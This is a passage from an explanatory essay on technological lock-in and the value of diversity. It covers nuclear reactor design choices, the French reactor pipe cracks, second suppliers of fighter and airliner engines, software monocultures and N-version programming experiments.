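| 4 | Light water | 12 | 9 | Light water | 3, 1 |
| 5 | Light water | 13 | 9 | Light water | 4, 1 |
| 6 | Gas | 12 | 11 | Light water | 5, 1 |
| 7 | Gas | 13 | 11 | Light water | 6, 1 |

The sixth company prefers gas but chooses light water, because light water is three reactors ahead and that extra experience outweighs the company's preference. Every later company will choose light water for the same reason. If the three companies that prefer gas had come first, all seven would have built gas reactors.

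Lock-in happens once the lead exceeds the strength of the buyers' preference divided by the value that each adoption adds. Here that ratio is 2 ÷ 1, so a lead of three is enough. If companies follow their natural preference when both technologies are worth the same to them, each technology starts with a 50 percent chance of winning, and lock-in takes nine purchases on average.

If the Navy has already built two light water reactors when the first company arrives, light water's chance of winning rises from 50 to 83 percent. With three, light water is certain to win. By the end of 1960, the real Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction.

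Some evidence suggests that reactors had increasing returns. Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and completing a second cut it by a further 4 percent. But those gains shrink quickly, and Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of experience run out. Learning to build more cheaply may therefore not be enough to explain why light water reactors have dominated for decades. Lindberg adds other causes, including large fixed costs and safety regulations that developed around light water reactors and make other types harder to license.

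Arthur's model also implies that governments will find it very hard to keep two competing technologies in wide use. Once a market has locked in to one, a small subsidy for the other achieves nothing because the gap in value is already too wide. A large subsidy can tip the whole market the other way and drive out the previously dominant technology.

### How one bad result can end a design

Cowan also gives an explanation that doesn't depend on reactors improving with use. Buyers find out how good a technology is only by trying it, so after a disappointing trial they may abandon a good design and never learn of their mistake. Mathematicians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates.

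Suppose a familiar reactor runs well in 55 percent of years. A new design seems equally likely to be good, running well in 80 percent of years, or poor, running well in only 40 percent. The new design is expected to run well in 60 percent of years, so a power company tries it.

If the first year goes badly, the company lowers its estimate of the chance that the design is good from 50 to 25 percent, because a poor design is three times as likely as a good one to have a bad year. The design's expected performance falls to 50 percent, which is worse than the familiar reactor's, so the next company sensibly buys the familiar one. Nobody runs the new design after that, so no further results can restore its reputation. A good design will have a bad first year 20 percent of the time.

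A planner would keep testing longer than a single company would, because the results would help every later buyer. The company pays the full cost of a bad year but gets only a small part of that benefit. The car researchers in Acemoglu's example neglected alternatives for a similar reason.

This may have happened to the Navy's sodium-cooled reactor, which was tried in one submarine and which Lindberg considers superior in other respects. Good results can also come too late to matter. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors had looked better than other types in reliability and availability since the mid-1980s, according to Cowan, but by then most of the world's orders had gone to light-water reactors.

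### Was light water the worse design?

In the paper's abstract, Cowan calls light water inferior to other technologies. Part of the evidence comes from International Atomic Energy Agency operating records through 1987, in which heavy water reactors performed best on average. These averages don't account for differences in regulation between countries. When Cowan gives each country equal weight, light water looks much better, largely because of excellent results in Belgium and Sweden, but still not as good as heavy water.

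The cost of nuclear electricity depends on the operator's skill as well as the reactor's design. Cowan gives two estimates of the cost of electricity from Candu, the Canadian heavy water reactor. The lower one assumes that the reactor runs as much as it would under the utility Ontario Hydro. A design can therefore look better than it is when a few capable operators run its reactors.

Even perfect records could not show which reactor design was superior, because Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit had it been the one to survive. Light water had far more money and experience behind it than its rivals. With equal support, the rivals might have improved more, or they might have run into expensive problems that only a large fleet would have uncovered. According to Puffert's summary in *Path Dependence*, Cowan concluded that there are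 scientific and engineering reasons to believe that other designs may have been superior after equal development.

The people who made the choice had little reason to think it wrong. In 1954 Theodore Stern summarised cost estimates for several designs, in mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour:

| Design | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Boiling water (a light water type) | 6.4 |
| Fast breeder | 6.5 |
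| Pressurised water (a light water type) | 6.8 |
| Sodium-cooled, graphite-moderated | 10.3 |

Light water had the lowest estimate, but Stern warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty. If there was a mistake, it was to stop comparing designs while so little was known about them.

### The objection from Liebowitz and Margolis

Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that nobody has demonstrated a case of a market locking in an inferior technology when a better one was within reach. They distinguish choices that look bad only in hindsight from choices that people could have improved on with what they knew at the time, and they count only the second kind as market failures. For such a failure to occur, someone must know, or be able to find out, that another technology is better, and switching to it must gain more than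 it costs. Anyone in that position could make money from the switch, so the mistake shouldn't last.

In an example of Arthur's, all buyers have the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to each of its first ten buyers, and its value to each buyer rises by 1 with every later group of ten. Technology B starts at 4 and rises by 3 with each group. Buyers who look only at the present all choose A. After 100 buyers, the total value is 1,450, compared with 1,750 if everyone had chosen B.

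But suppose someone owns B and foresees how its value will grow. The owner could keep A, the inferior technology, from getting started by paying the first ten buyers 6 each and the next ten 3 each, a total of 90, to make B as attractive as A. The third group needs no payment, because by then B is also worth 10. From the fourth group onwards, B is worth more than a first purchase of A, and the owner could charge for the difference, up to a total of 840 by the hundredth buyer.

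Subsidies for early reactors helped light water, the design that was already ahead. Westinghouse and General Electric absorbed the cost overruns of early buyers in the hope of selling to later buyers, and the American government subsidised light water abroad. This spending shows that the companies and the government expected light water to do well, but not that they had compared it fairly with the alternatives. No firm that owned another design could have known what that design would be worth after 100 reactors had been built, so none could work out how large a subsidy to risk.

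Puffert replies that the interesting cases of lock-in usually do involve poor foresight, and that they matter even if nobody could have avoided the mistake. His best example of costly lock-in is Britain's small coal wagons. Replacing them and the equipment built around them would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a return of about 24 percent. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and the mines and other private owners had legal rights that made scrapping them expensive. The wagons stayed until the government nationalised the railways and mines after the Second World War. Even here, Liebowitz and Margolis could ask whether changing those rights earlier would have been worth the cost.

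Their argument is also weaker outside ordinary markets. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) say in *Path Dependence* that claims of inferior lock-in lack empirical support in private markets but that less is known about other settings. Rickover worked outside private markets, where he was not spending his own money and no competitor could profit by correcting him.

Judging by the evidence from the 1950s, light-water reactors were a reasonable choice, but people made it too early. As with petrol cars, even the best choice can expose its users to a shared defect, as France discovered in 2021.

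### The cracks in the French reactors

France replaced its own graphite design with pressurised water reactors, which it built at first under licence from Westinghouse. At the end of 2021 the state-controlled power company EDF operated 56 of them. ASN's *Les centrales électronucléaires* (2014) describes the reactors as technically close to one another and forming a standardised fleet. (ASN was the French nuclear safety regulator.) They belonged to four main series:

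| Series | Capacity of each reactor | Number | Vulnerability to the cracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 MW | 900 megawatts | 32 | None or slight |
| P4 | 1,300 megawatts | 8 | None or slight |
| P'4 | 1,300 megawatts | 12 | Vulnerable or highly vulnerable |
| N4 | 1,450 megawatts | 4 | Vulnerable or highly vulnerable |

In October 2021 EDF was carrying out the ten-yearly inspection of Civaux 1, an N4 reactor in western France. Inspectors used ultrasound to check some pipes for thermal fatigue, which is damage from repeated heating and cooling, but found stress corrosion instead. EDF (2025) defines this as cracking caused by mechanical stress and an aggressive environment acting together. Cracks start on the inner surface and spread between the grains of the metal.

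The pipes belonged to the safety injection system, which pumps water into the core in an emergency. A break could have let coolant escape from the reactor, although EDF and the authorities said backup systems would still have cooled it.

Engineers had seen stress corrosion elsewhere in French reactors but did not expect it in these pipes, because they were stainless steel, which ASN says experts consider resistant to it. ASN's commissioners wrote in their editorial on 2022 that nobody had met the problem in this location on any pressurised water reactor in the world. Inspections ten years earlier had missed it. When EDF rechecked the old ultrasound results from the other N4 reactors, it found signals that inspectors had dismissed as spurious, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An official report on reactor maintenance, available from Vie publique, calls the cracking a rare anomaly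 that EDF discovered by chance in an unexpected place.

EDF shut down the two reactors at Chooz as a precaution because they had the same design as those at Civaux (EDF, 2022). It then found similar cracks at Penly 1, a P'4 reactor, so the problem was not limited to one series. The company took the 12 reactors it considered most at risk off the grid, cut out suspect sections of pipe and examined them in laboratories. It also had to develop a new ultrasound method to measure the depth of cracks.

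The investigation identified the pipe layout as a main cause. In the newer reactors, warm and cool water settled into separate layers inside the pipes, and the temperature difference put extra stress on the bends near the welds. The 900 MW and P4 reactors had a different layout that made them much less vulnerable. Two veterans of the French nuclear industry told Nuclear Engineering International that designers had been asked to make the pipes of the later series more compact to save on construction.

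### What the shutdowns cost

EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* reports that the fleet's load factor fell from 67 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2022. Load factor is the electricity generated as a share of what the fleet could have generated at full power all year. Output fell from 360.7 to 279 terawatt-hours, the lowest since 1992. At one point only 25 of the 56 reactors were running.

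Not all of the missing capacity was due to the cracks. The grid company RTE calculated how much was unavailable on average in 2022 and why:

| Cause | Average capacity lost |
|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | 10.5 gigawatts |
| Stress corrosion | 10.2 gigawatts |
| Maintenance that the pandemic had delayed | 2.8 gigawatts |
| Other causes | 3.9 gigawatts |

The cracks therefore took out 10.2 gigawatts, about a sixth of the fleet's 61.4, in a year when the fleet was already short of capacity. If EDF had used those 10.2 gigawatts at the same rate as its available reactors that year, they would have produced about 80 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as the whole fall in output.

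EDF had promised its customers more electricity than it could now generate, so it had to buy the rest on the European market. Prices were extremely high, mainly because Russia had cut its gas deliveries. Nuclear Engineering International puts the cost to EDF at about €29 billion, which contributed to a record net loss of €17.9 billion.

The regulator had warned of this kind of event nine years earlier. In May 2013 its chairman, Pierre-Franck Chevet, said that a generic fault, meaning one that many reactors share, could lead the regulator to require several of them to shut down at the same time. He thought this was plausible and that the electricity system needed spare capacity for it (ASN, 2013). A member of parliament repeated the warning in the National Assembly two weeks after the regulator had issued a formal opinion on energy policy (Assemblée nationale, *Séance du 30 mai 2013*, 2013).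 It was possible to predict that a standardised fleet would one day have a defect in common, and to prepare for it, even though nobody could have predicted cracks in those particular pipes.

### Repairs, and a different kind of crack

EDF had a remedy within months. It replaced sections of pipe on ten reactors in 2022 and planned to treat the other six in 2023. By late March 2023 suppliers had delivered 450 pipe bends, and workers had installed 340 of them. All four N4 reactors were back in service by 10 May. Fixing the worst of the problem took roughly two years, as it had with the American corn crop, and did not require a new kind of reactor.

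Early in 2023, a deeper crack turned up at Penly 1, on a straight pipe, so the layout could not explain it. The crack was 23 millimetres deep in a 27-millimetre wall and extended about a quarter of the way around the pipe. It was at a weld that workers had repaired twice during construction, first to align the pipes and then to correct a fault in the weld. EDF searched its records and found 320 repaired welds in the two affected safety systems, 69 of which it considered especially prone to stress corrosion.

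Some older reactors had these welds too, including Cruas 2, a 900 MW unit and one of the two reactors that the regulator examined most closely. Differences in layout had protected the older reactors from the original defect but not from this one, which came from a repair practice that builders had used across the fleet.

EDF planned to inspect all the repaired welds by the end of 2025. Energy Market Price's *Potential defects identified in French nuclear reactors* (2025) reports that ultrasound tests of pipes at Civaux 2 in June of that year produced two signals that might have been new defects, although the regulator had not confirmed that they were stress corrosion. Nuclear Engineering International reported that EDF had already repaired those pipes. The regulator's successor, ASNR, writes in its review of 2025 that EDF continued to inspect the affected pipes that year. The emergency is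 over, but EDF still has to check for stress corrosion in 2026.

### What standardisation saved

The losses of 2022 have to be weighed against the savings from standardisation. Zimmerman's estimate implies that a reactor could cost about 16 percent less to build once two others were complete. Operating a standardised fleet is also cheaper. EDF carries out the ten-yearly safety review of its twenty 1,300 MW reactors partly as a single study of the issues they share (Greenpeace, *Analyse des risques des réacteurs de 1 300 MW en France*, 2024). Standardisation also helped with the repair, since EDF could diagnose the fault on a few reactors and order the same parts for all the others.

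The €29 billion overstates what standardisation cost. Reactors of many different designs would also have had defects and might have lost just as much electricity over time, but the losses would have been spread over many years. The €29 billion comes to about €355 per megawatt-hour of lost output. If EDF had lost the same amount of electricity gradually, in years when replacement power cost, say, €50 per megawatt-hour, it would have paid about €4 billion. The other €25 billion came from losing so much in a single year when replacement power was expensive.

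The defect cost €25 billion, or about €450 million for each of the 56 reactors. A 16 percent saving on construction would cover that only if each reactor would otherwise have cost at least €2.8 billion. Savings on maintenance and safety reviews continue for decades and would lower that threshold, but a second defect on the same scale would raise it. This comparison also depends heavily on the price of gas in 2022, which had nothing to do with reactor design.

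If most of the savings come from the first two plants, as Zimmerman estimates, a country that builds 56 reactors can divide them among several designs and still build each one cheaply. Even the smallest French series had four reactors. Full standardisation would have saved little more on construction, and it could have exposed every reactor to the same fault. Zimmerman's figures leave out the spare parts, training and safety studies that each extra design needs, but they suggest that moderate variety costs much less than building every reactor differently.

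### The pipe layout

Variety in the French fleet both caused the damage and limited it. EDF would probably have avoided the original cracks if it had kept the older layout for all 56 reactors, but all 56 might have been vulnerable if it had used the compact layout from the start. Because it changed the layout partway through, 16 reactors were vulnerable. These were the larger ones, so they made up 29 percent of the fleet but about 35 percent of its capacity. As in the earlier example of four designs, variety made some loss more likely but total loss much less likely.

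Nobody at EDF had chosen that variety for resilience. The designers wanted cheaper reactors, and the pipe layout was one of the things they changed. Anyone measuring the fleet's disparity in 2020 would probably have compared the reactors' size, age and fuel type, and would have had no reason to include the shape of the pipes in a backup system. The four series were very similar on most other measures, and a defect in something they all shared could have closed the whole fleet.

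France had no other kind of reactor to fall back on in that case. It could have bought electricity from its neighbours, burned more gas or reduced demand, but building another type of reactor would have taken far longer than replacing a few pipes. Governments and power companies did not turn to other types of reactor after past accidents and cost overruns, and Lindberg expects that they would give up nuclear power altogether if confidence in light water technology collapsed.

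## Jet engines and the price of a second supplier

Unlike France, which relied on one kind of reactor, the US Air Force once paid for a second kind of fighter engine. Congress later tried to do the same for the F-35, so there are official estimates of what a second engine costs.

### The F100 and the F110

Pratt & Whitney's F100 engine entered service in 1974 and powered the Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. It produced twice as much thrust for its weight as earlier fighter engines. But it had two serious defects, as Camm explains in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*. Under certain conditions it stalled, and the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight, which was especially dangerous in the single-engine F-16. It also wore out quickly, which made maintenance expensive. The Air Force and Pratt could not agree on who should pay to fix these problems.

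Pratt's rival General Electric (GE) had lost the competitions to power the F-14, F-15 and F-16, which shut it out of the American market for fighter engines. In 1975 it used its own money to develop a demonstration engine, drawing on one it had designed for the B-1 bomber. The Navy wasn't interested, but the Air Force began funding the engine in 1979. According to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*, an article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*, Congress provided $82.5 million and the Air Force moved another $33 million from a different project. The Air Force wanted a more responsive Pratt and a "standby, demonstrated technology".

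GE's engine became the F110, and Pratt developed an improved F100 to compete with it. In 1984 the Air Force decided to buy both. In the first year GE supplied engines for F-16s and Pratt for F-15s, according to GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984). (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits federal spending for Congress.) After that, the two companies competed each year for shares of the engine orders.

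Both engines reached the Air Force in 1986, on schedule and without cost overruns. Camm attributes this partly to low technical risk, because both companies were adapting engines they already had. Even so, the Air Force got its alternative seven years after it started paying for one and twelve years after the F100 entered service.

Competition seems to have lowered prices, although estimates of the savings differ. *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan 2007), testimony on behalf of GAO, cites Air Force records from the first four years of the competition. The Air Force saved nearly 30 percent on buying engines, about 16 percent on running them and about 21 percent overall, compared with the programme's original cost estimate. *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition* (Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues 2012), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, found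 savings of 11 to 18 percent on the purchase price in this competition and a smaller Navy one. The second estimate is more useful for judging competition because it is based on what a single supplier would probably have charged as it gained experience.

The evidence on reliability is weaker. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the new engines had to run for at least 4,000 cycles between overhauls of their hottest parts, up from 1,800. But Woolsey and colleagues found that the new engines were no more reliable than two engines of the period that had faced no such competition. Engine makers had adopted tougher testing methods in the 1970s, which may explain much of the improvement. There is wider agreement that Pratt became easier to deal with, and the Air Force obtained warranties and fixed prices.

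### A second engine for the F-35

The F-35 is a single-engine fighter, and the Pentagon planned to buy 2,443 of them for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. Pratt & Whitney's F135 was the main engine. Congress worried that Pratt would have a monopoly on fighter engines and in 1996 ordered an alternative, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"*. GE and Rolls-Royce developed it as the F136. The two engines had different designs, but mechanics could fit either one in any F-35.

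Supporters hoped to repeat the savings of the 1980s, but they also wanted to protect the fleet from a shared defect. Pratt had derived the F135 from the engine in the F-22, and Sullivan warned that almost all American fighters could come to depend on similar engine cores from one company. Woolsey and colleagues report that engine problems had already grounded the B-1B bomber fleet from December 1990 to February 1991. Engine problems also grounded AV-8B Harriers ten times between 2000 and the time of the study, and the worst of these groundings affected two-thirds of the fleet for up to a year.

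Pentagon advisory groups recommended continuing with the second engine in 1998 and 2002, expecting clear benefits for the fleet's readiness but only marginal savings. In its budget for 2007, however, the Pentagon stopped asking for money for the F136. It argued that relying on one supplier carried little risk and that competition would not save enough to cover the cost. Congress kept funding the engine and ordered independent studies of the cost.

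| Source | Extra cost of a second engine | Savings needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, 2007 | $3.6–4.5 billion | 10.3–12.3% of lifetime engine costs |
| Woolsey and colleagues, from their 2007 study | $8.8 billion | 40% of purchase costs, or 18% of purchase and support costs |
| GAO, 2010 | $4.5–5.7 billion | 10.1–12.6% of lifetime engine costs |

GAO used 2002 dollars while Woolsey and colleagues used 2006 dollars, but this explains little of the difference. In 2007 GAO assumed that supporting two types of engine would cost no more than supporting one, because the aircraft would fly the same number of hours. Woolsey and colleagues estimated that supporting two would cost $4.6 billion more. Each engine would need its own engineers, software and improvement programme, and repairs would cost more because each company would make fewer parts.

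They also expected that adding a second engine would make the F-35 fleet's engines take longer to become reliable, maturing in 2017 instead of 2015. Engineers find and fix many faults only as flying hours accumulate, and splitting the fleet between two engines would mean each type flew fewer hours a year. Faults would therefore last longer, although a second engine would limit the damage any one of them could do.

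### What the insurance would have cost

The studies examined whether savings from competition would cover the cost of the second engine. For resilience, the more useful figure is the cost that would have remained after any savings, since that is how much the added protection would have cost.

Woolsey and colleagues converted future costs to their value in 2007, which reduced the $8.8 billion to $5.1 billion. On the same basis, buying the engines would cost about $13 billion, and buying and supporting them about $29 billion. If competition lowered only the purchase price, by the 11 to 18 percent seen in the past, it would save $1.4 to $2.3 billion. That would leave $2.8 to $3.7 billion of the $5.1 billion as the price of the insurance, or 10 to 13 percent of the engines' lifetime cost.

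If competition lowered support costs by the same percentages, the remaining cost would fall to between zero and $1.9 billion. GAO thought it was reasonable to expect such savings. Woolsey and colleagues found no data to test that, because the Pentagon had not usually made companies compete for purchases and support together.

Nobody in these studies estimated the cost of a grounding, but a rough estimate is possible. Sullivan puts the cost of developing, buying and maintaining the American F-35s at more than $338 billion and assumes that each aircraft will last 30 years, so a full fleet costs about $11 billion per year of service. If half the aircraft had a different engine, a defect that would otherwise ground the whole fleet for a year would leave half of it flying, saving about $5.6 billion. If the grounding happened twenty years after 2007, that saving would be worth about $3 billion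 in 2007 at the study's discount rate of 3 percent.

By this measure, the second engine was worth buying if it would prevent about one year-long grounding of the whole fleet. Such a grounding would be considerably worse than what happened to the B-1B. But in a war, fighters are worth far more than their running costs, so preventing even a short grounding could justify the expense. The Pentagon's decision to go without a second engine was defensible, but it depended on a judgment about rare events that the cost studies couldn't settle.

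In February 2010 the Pentagon estimated that supporting the second engine, the F136, would cost another $2.9 billion through 2016, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that GAO questioned the estimate, which relied on loose assumptions and data from 2007. The Pentagon still cancelled the F136 in 2011. By March 2007, Congress had already provided about $1.4 billion for the engine, which never entered service.

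### The fire in 2014

In June 2014, an F135 engine caught fire as an F-35 began its take-off from a base in Florida. Fan blades had rubbed too hard against the surrounding seal, overheating and cracking part of the rotor. The Pentagon grounded the fleet in early July and allowed flights to resume, with restrictions, less than two weeks later.

The F136 would have helped little in 2014, although Congress had paid for it to prevent this kind of grounding. Under the plan Sullivan described, full competition would have started in 2012, and aircraft took about two years to deliver, so only a small part of the fleet could have had the second engine by the time of the fire. The grounding was also short, and the fleet was still small.

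The F135 had a different problem in the early 2020s, when slow repairs of the engine's core left some F-35s without a working engine. A second engine would have come with its own spare parts and repair equipment, which Woolsey and colleagues counted among its costs. This duplication would have been useful in a shortage, as long as the second engine did not have a repair backlog of its own.

### The defect in Pratt's airliner engine

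Airlines already have the choice that Congress wanted for the F-35. They can order the Airbus A320neo with either Pratt's geared turbofan or the LEAP, which GE makes in a joint venture with the French company Safran.

In 2023 Pratt found that some of the metal powder used to make the geared turbofan's rotating discs was contaminated, which could cause the discs to crack. Like the repaired welds in the French reactors, the flaw came from manufacturing, not the engine's basic design. The consultancy IBA estimated that up to 3,000 engines could be affected (Air Freight News, *IBA Commentary*, 2023).

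Pratt's parent company, RTX (2023), announced that 600 to 700 engines would need to come off aircraft by the end of 2026, on top of those already due for maintenance. Airlines would also have to inspect discs every 2,800 to 3,800 flights and replace them after 5,000 to 7,000. AviationPros' *Pratt & Whitney Investigation To Take Hundreds of Jets Out of Service* reported that RTX expected an average of 350 grounded aircraft from 2024 to 2026, with a peak of 600 to 650. Aviation Week's *Pratt GTF Repair Plan Jolts Beleaguered Airline Industry* counted 1,354 aircraft with the engine in 2023, so nearly half of them would be grounded at the forecast peak.

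Much of the forecast disruption came from waiting for repairs. A shortage of materials at repair shops had grounded about 10 percent of the fleet before the extra removals, according to Aviation Week's *RTX Removal Program To Address GTF Problems*. The expected time for each repair had also risen from 60 days to as many as 300. If each of 650 extra removals grounded one aircraft for 60 days, an average of about 32 aircraft would be out of service between September 2023 and the end of 2026. At 300 days, the average would be about 160. Spare repair capacity could therefore have prevented much of the harm without a second engine design.

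In 2023 RTX set aside $2.9 billion for the problem to cover its 51 percent share of the programme, which implies about $5.7 billion for all the partners. As of June 2026, RTX still expected to pay customers $0.4 billion in compensation and groundings to stay elevated through the end of the year (RTX, 2026).

The number of grounded aircraft fell by 25 percent in the first half of 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Airlines get grounded jets flying again, but engine bills linger* (2026). It stayed roughly level in the third quarter because heavy summer flying sent more engines in for repair, even though Pratt's repair output was more than 35 percent higher than a year earlier. RTX said in its *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that it expected a further fall in the fourth quarter. The disruption has lasted more than three years, longer than the recovery from the corn blight or the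 worst of the French reactor cracks.

### Two suppliers without a quick switch

The effect on an airline depended mainly on which engine it had chosen years earlier. Wizz Air, which had chosen the geared turbofan for its A320neo-family aircraft, had to ground part of its fleet. EasyJet flies the same family of aircraft with LEAP engines and did not have to remove any engines for this defect. The LEAP has had durability problems too, and GE Aerospace (2026) is still introducing longer-lasting parts, so easyJet's choice did not protect it from engine trouble in general.

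Wizz Air couldn't simply fit LEAP engines to its grounded aircraft. The two versions of the A320neo are certified separately and have different engine mountings, housings and control systems. An airline that wants the other engine effectively has to buy or lease another aircraft.

GE had no large stock of engines to offer either. GE reports strong demand for the LEAP, and airlines worldwide are waiting for more than 18,000 new aircraft, according to *Solving the supply chain issue* (Fox, 2026), a presentation for the airline association IATA. Leeham News (2026) reported that Pratt had to divide scarce materials between new engines for Airbus and repairs for grounded aircraft. Airbus has claimed damages for late engines, according to AirInsight, and does not expect Pratt's deliveries to return to near normal until 2028.

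Airlines instead leased spare engines and extra aircraft, kept older jets in service and cut flights. By Fox's figures, which cover all engine makers, longer repairs added $2.6 billion to the industry's engine leasing costs in 2025. At one point, engine problems grounded up to 20 percent of Air New Zealand's fleet. The airline's chief executive told Reuters that it could take 12 to 18 months to end the extra leases, though most of the grounded aircraft are available again.

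Having two suppliers protected air travel as a whole, because aircraft with LEAP engines kept flying, but it didn't protect airlines that had bought only geared turbofans. An airline can protect itself by flying both types, but it must then pay for two sets of spare parts, tools and training, much as the Pentagon would have done. Most airlines can't justify that on price alone, and they have kept ordering the geared turbofan despite the defect. RTX received more than 800 orders and commitments for it in roughly the first nine months of 2026, including one from British Airways for up to 63 aircraft.

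Making the engines interchangeable would have removed only one of the obstacles to switching. The Pentagon planned to buy 2,443 F-35s over about 28 years, or 87 a year on average. If half of them had F135 engines and a defect made all those engines unusable, GE would have needed about 14 years to replace them, even if it built the 87 engines a year planned for both companies. Almost all the protection would have come from the other half of the fleet, which would already be flying with the F136.

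## Identical software and independently written software

Copies of a program are identical, so a flaw in one is in all of them, and an attacker who finds a way into one computer can use the same way into millions of others running the program. Jet engines of the same type vary slightly. The contaminated metal powder, for example, got into only some of Pratt's discs.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied this reasoning to Microsoft Windows, the operating system (the program that runs all the others) on most of the world's computers. It described reliance on one operating system as a security risk in itself, because a single virus could attack most computers at once.

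A shared flaw can do this kind of damage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but it included many that airlines and hospitals relied on. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing on restart, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 percent of its Windows installations were running again after six days and 99 percent after ten.

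These computers all ran both Windows and the Falcon security software. Windows machines with other security software kept working, and so did Macs that ran Falcon. Measuring diversity by operating system alone would have missed that the vulnerability also depended on shared security software.

### When identical computers are safer

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report with six others, later listed flaws in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he writes that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. He also thinks two systems are "little better than one", because biological diversity involves hundreds of varieties.

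The US Air Force faced this choice in 2007, when it was about to require nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Two Cornell computer scientists, Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider, held a workshop on the risks. The resulting report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, divides attacks into three kinds:

| Kind of attack | What the attacker exploits | Effect of identical computers |
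|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Unsafe settings, or unsafe programs that someone has installed | Safer, because experts can prepare one setup carefully |
| Technology | Mistakes by the people who wrote the software | Less safe, because one mistake exposes every machine |
| Trust | Computers on a network that trust each other | Safer, because a mixed network offers more ways in |

The third row shows that variety has the same drawback in security as it did with the four imaginary designs, where it made it more likely that something would fail. If breaking into any one computer gives an attacker the rest of the network, a small loss quickly becomes a total one, so variety makes a total loss more likely.

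Birman and Schneider believed that configuration attacks were the most common, but had no access to the classified data that could have confirmed this. They advised the Air Force to go ahead with identical desktops and to move quickly to Windows Vista, which stores parts of the operating system at different memory addresses on each machine. Many attacks depend on knowing those addresses, so an attack that works on one computer will probably just crash the next. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concludes that a monoculture with this kind of automated diversity is a sensible defence.

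Randomising memory addresses is an easy way to create disparity because engineers know which property attackers need and can vary only that. However, the protection depends on chance, and it turns break-ins into crashes, which is little help to a system that must keep running. It also does not protect against ordinary errors, because the same program gives the same wrong answer wherever it sits in memory. Protection against those errors requires programs that work in different ways.

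### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In 1978 software engineers proposed N-version programming. Several teams write their own programs from the same specification, a computer runs all of them, and the system uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

By the mid-1980s engineers were using pairs of programs in safety systems. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its wing flaps, and if their outputs differed, the system disconnected. On Swedish railways, a mismatch between the two programs turned the signals red. A pair like this is safe as long as the two programs don't make the same mistake at the same time.

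In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They asked 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions, and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Most of the conditions were geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size.

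Each student received 15 worked examples. The finished program had to pass 200 random tests, and the set was different for each student so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong.

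Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would have happened on about 127 tests if failures were independent. Given how often each program failed, independent failures would have led three or more programs to fail together on fewer than one of the million tests, but this happened on 704. Eight programs failed together on two tests.

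Separating the students did not prevent shared faults. In Knight and Leveson's first analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities. One involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. If they do, the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact mathematics but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. The student with the most experience of such systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the same mistakes as others.

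Voting would still have helped a great deal. From Knight and Leveson's counts, a vote among three programs chosen at random would have failed on about 37 of the million tests on average, compared with 702 for a single program, which makes the vote about 19 times as reliable. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one test, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of more than 30.

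Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper acknowledges that the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), that most of the students had little professional experience, and that the result might not extend to other problems. It concludes only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

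### Inputs that are hard for everyone

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained why programmers who never meet might still write programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on it. If two programs come from this pool at random, then:

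- The chance that one program fails is the average of θ(x) over all inputs.
- The chance that both fail is the average of θ(x)², because both have to fail on the same input.

The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs:

chance that both fail = (chance that one fails)² + variance of θ

Under independence, only the first term would be present. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, which is nearly always, so two programs from the same pool will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

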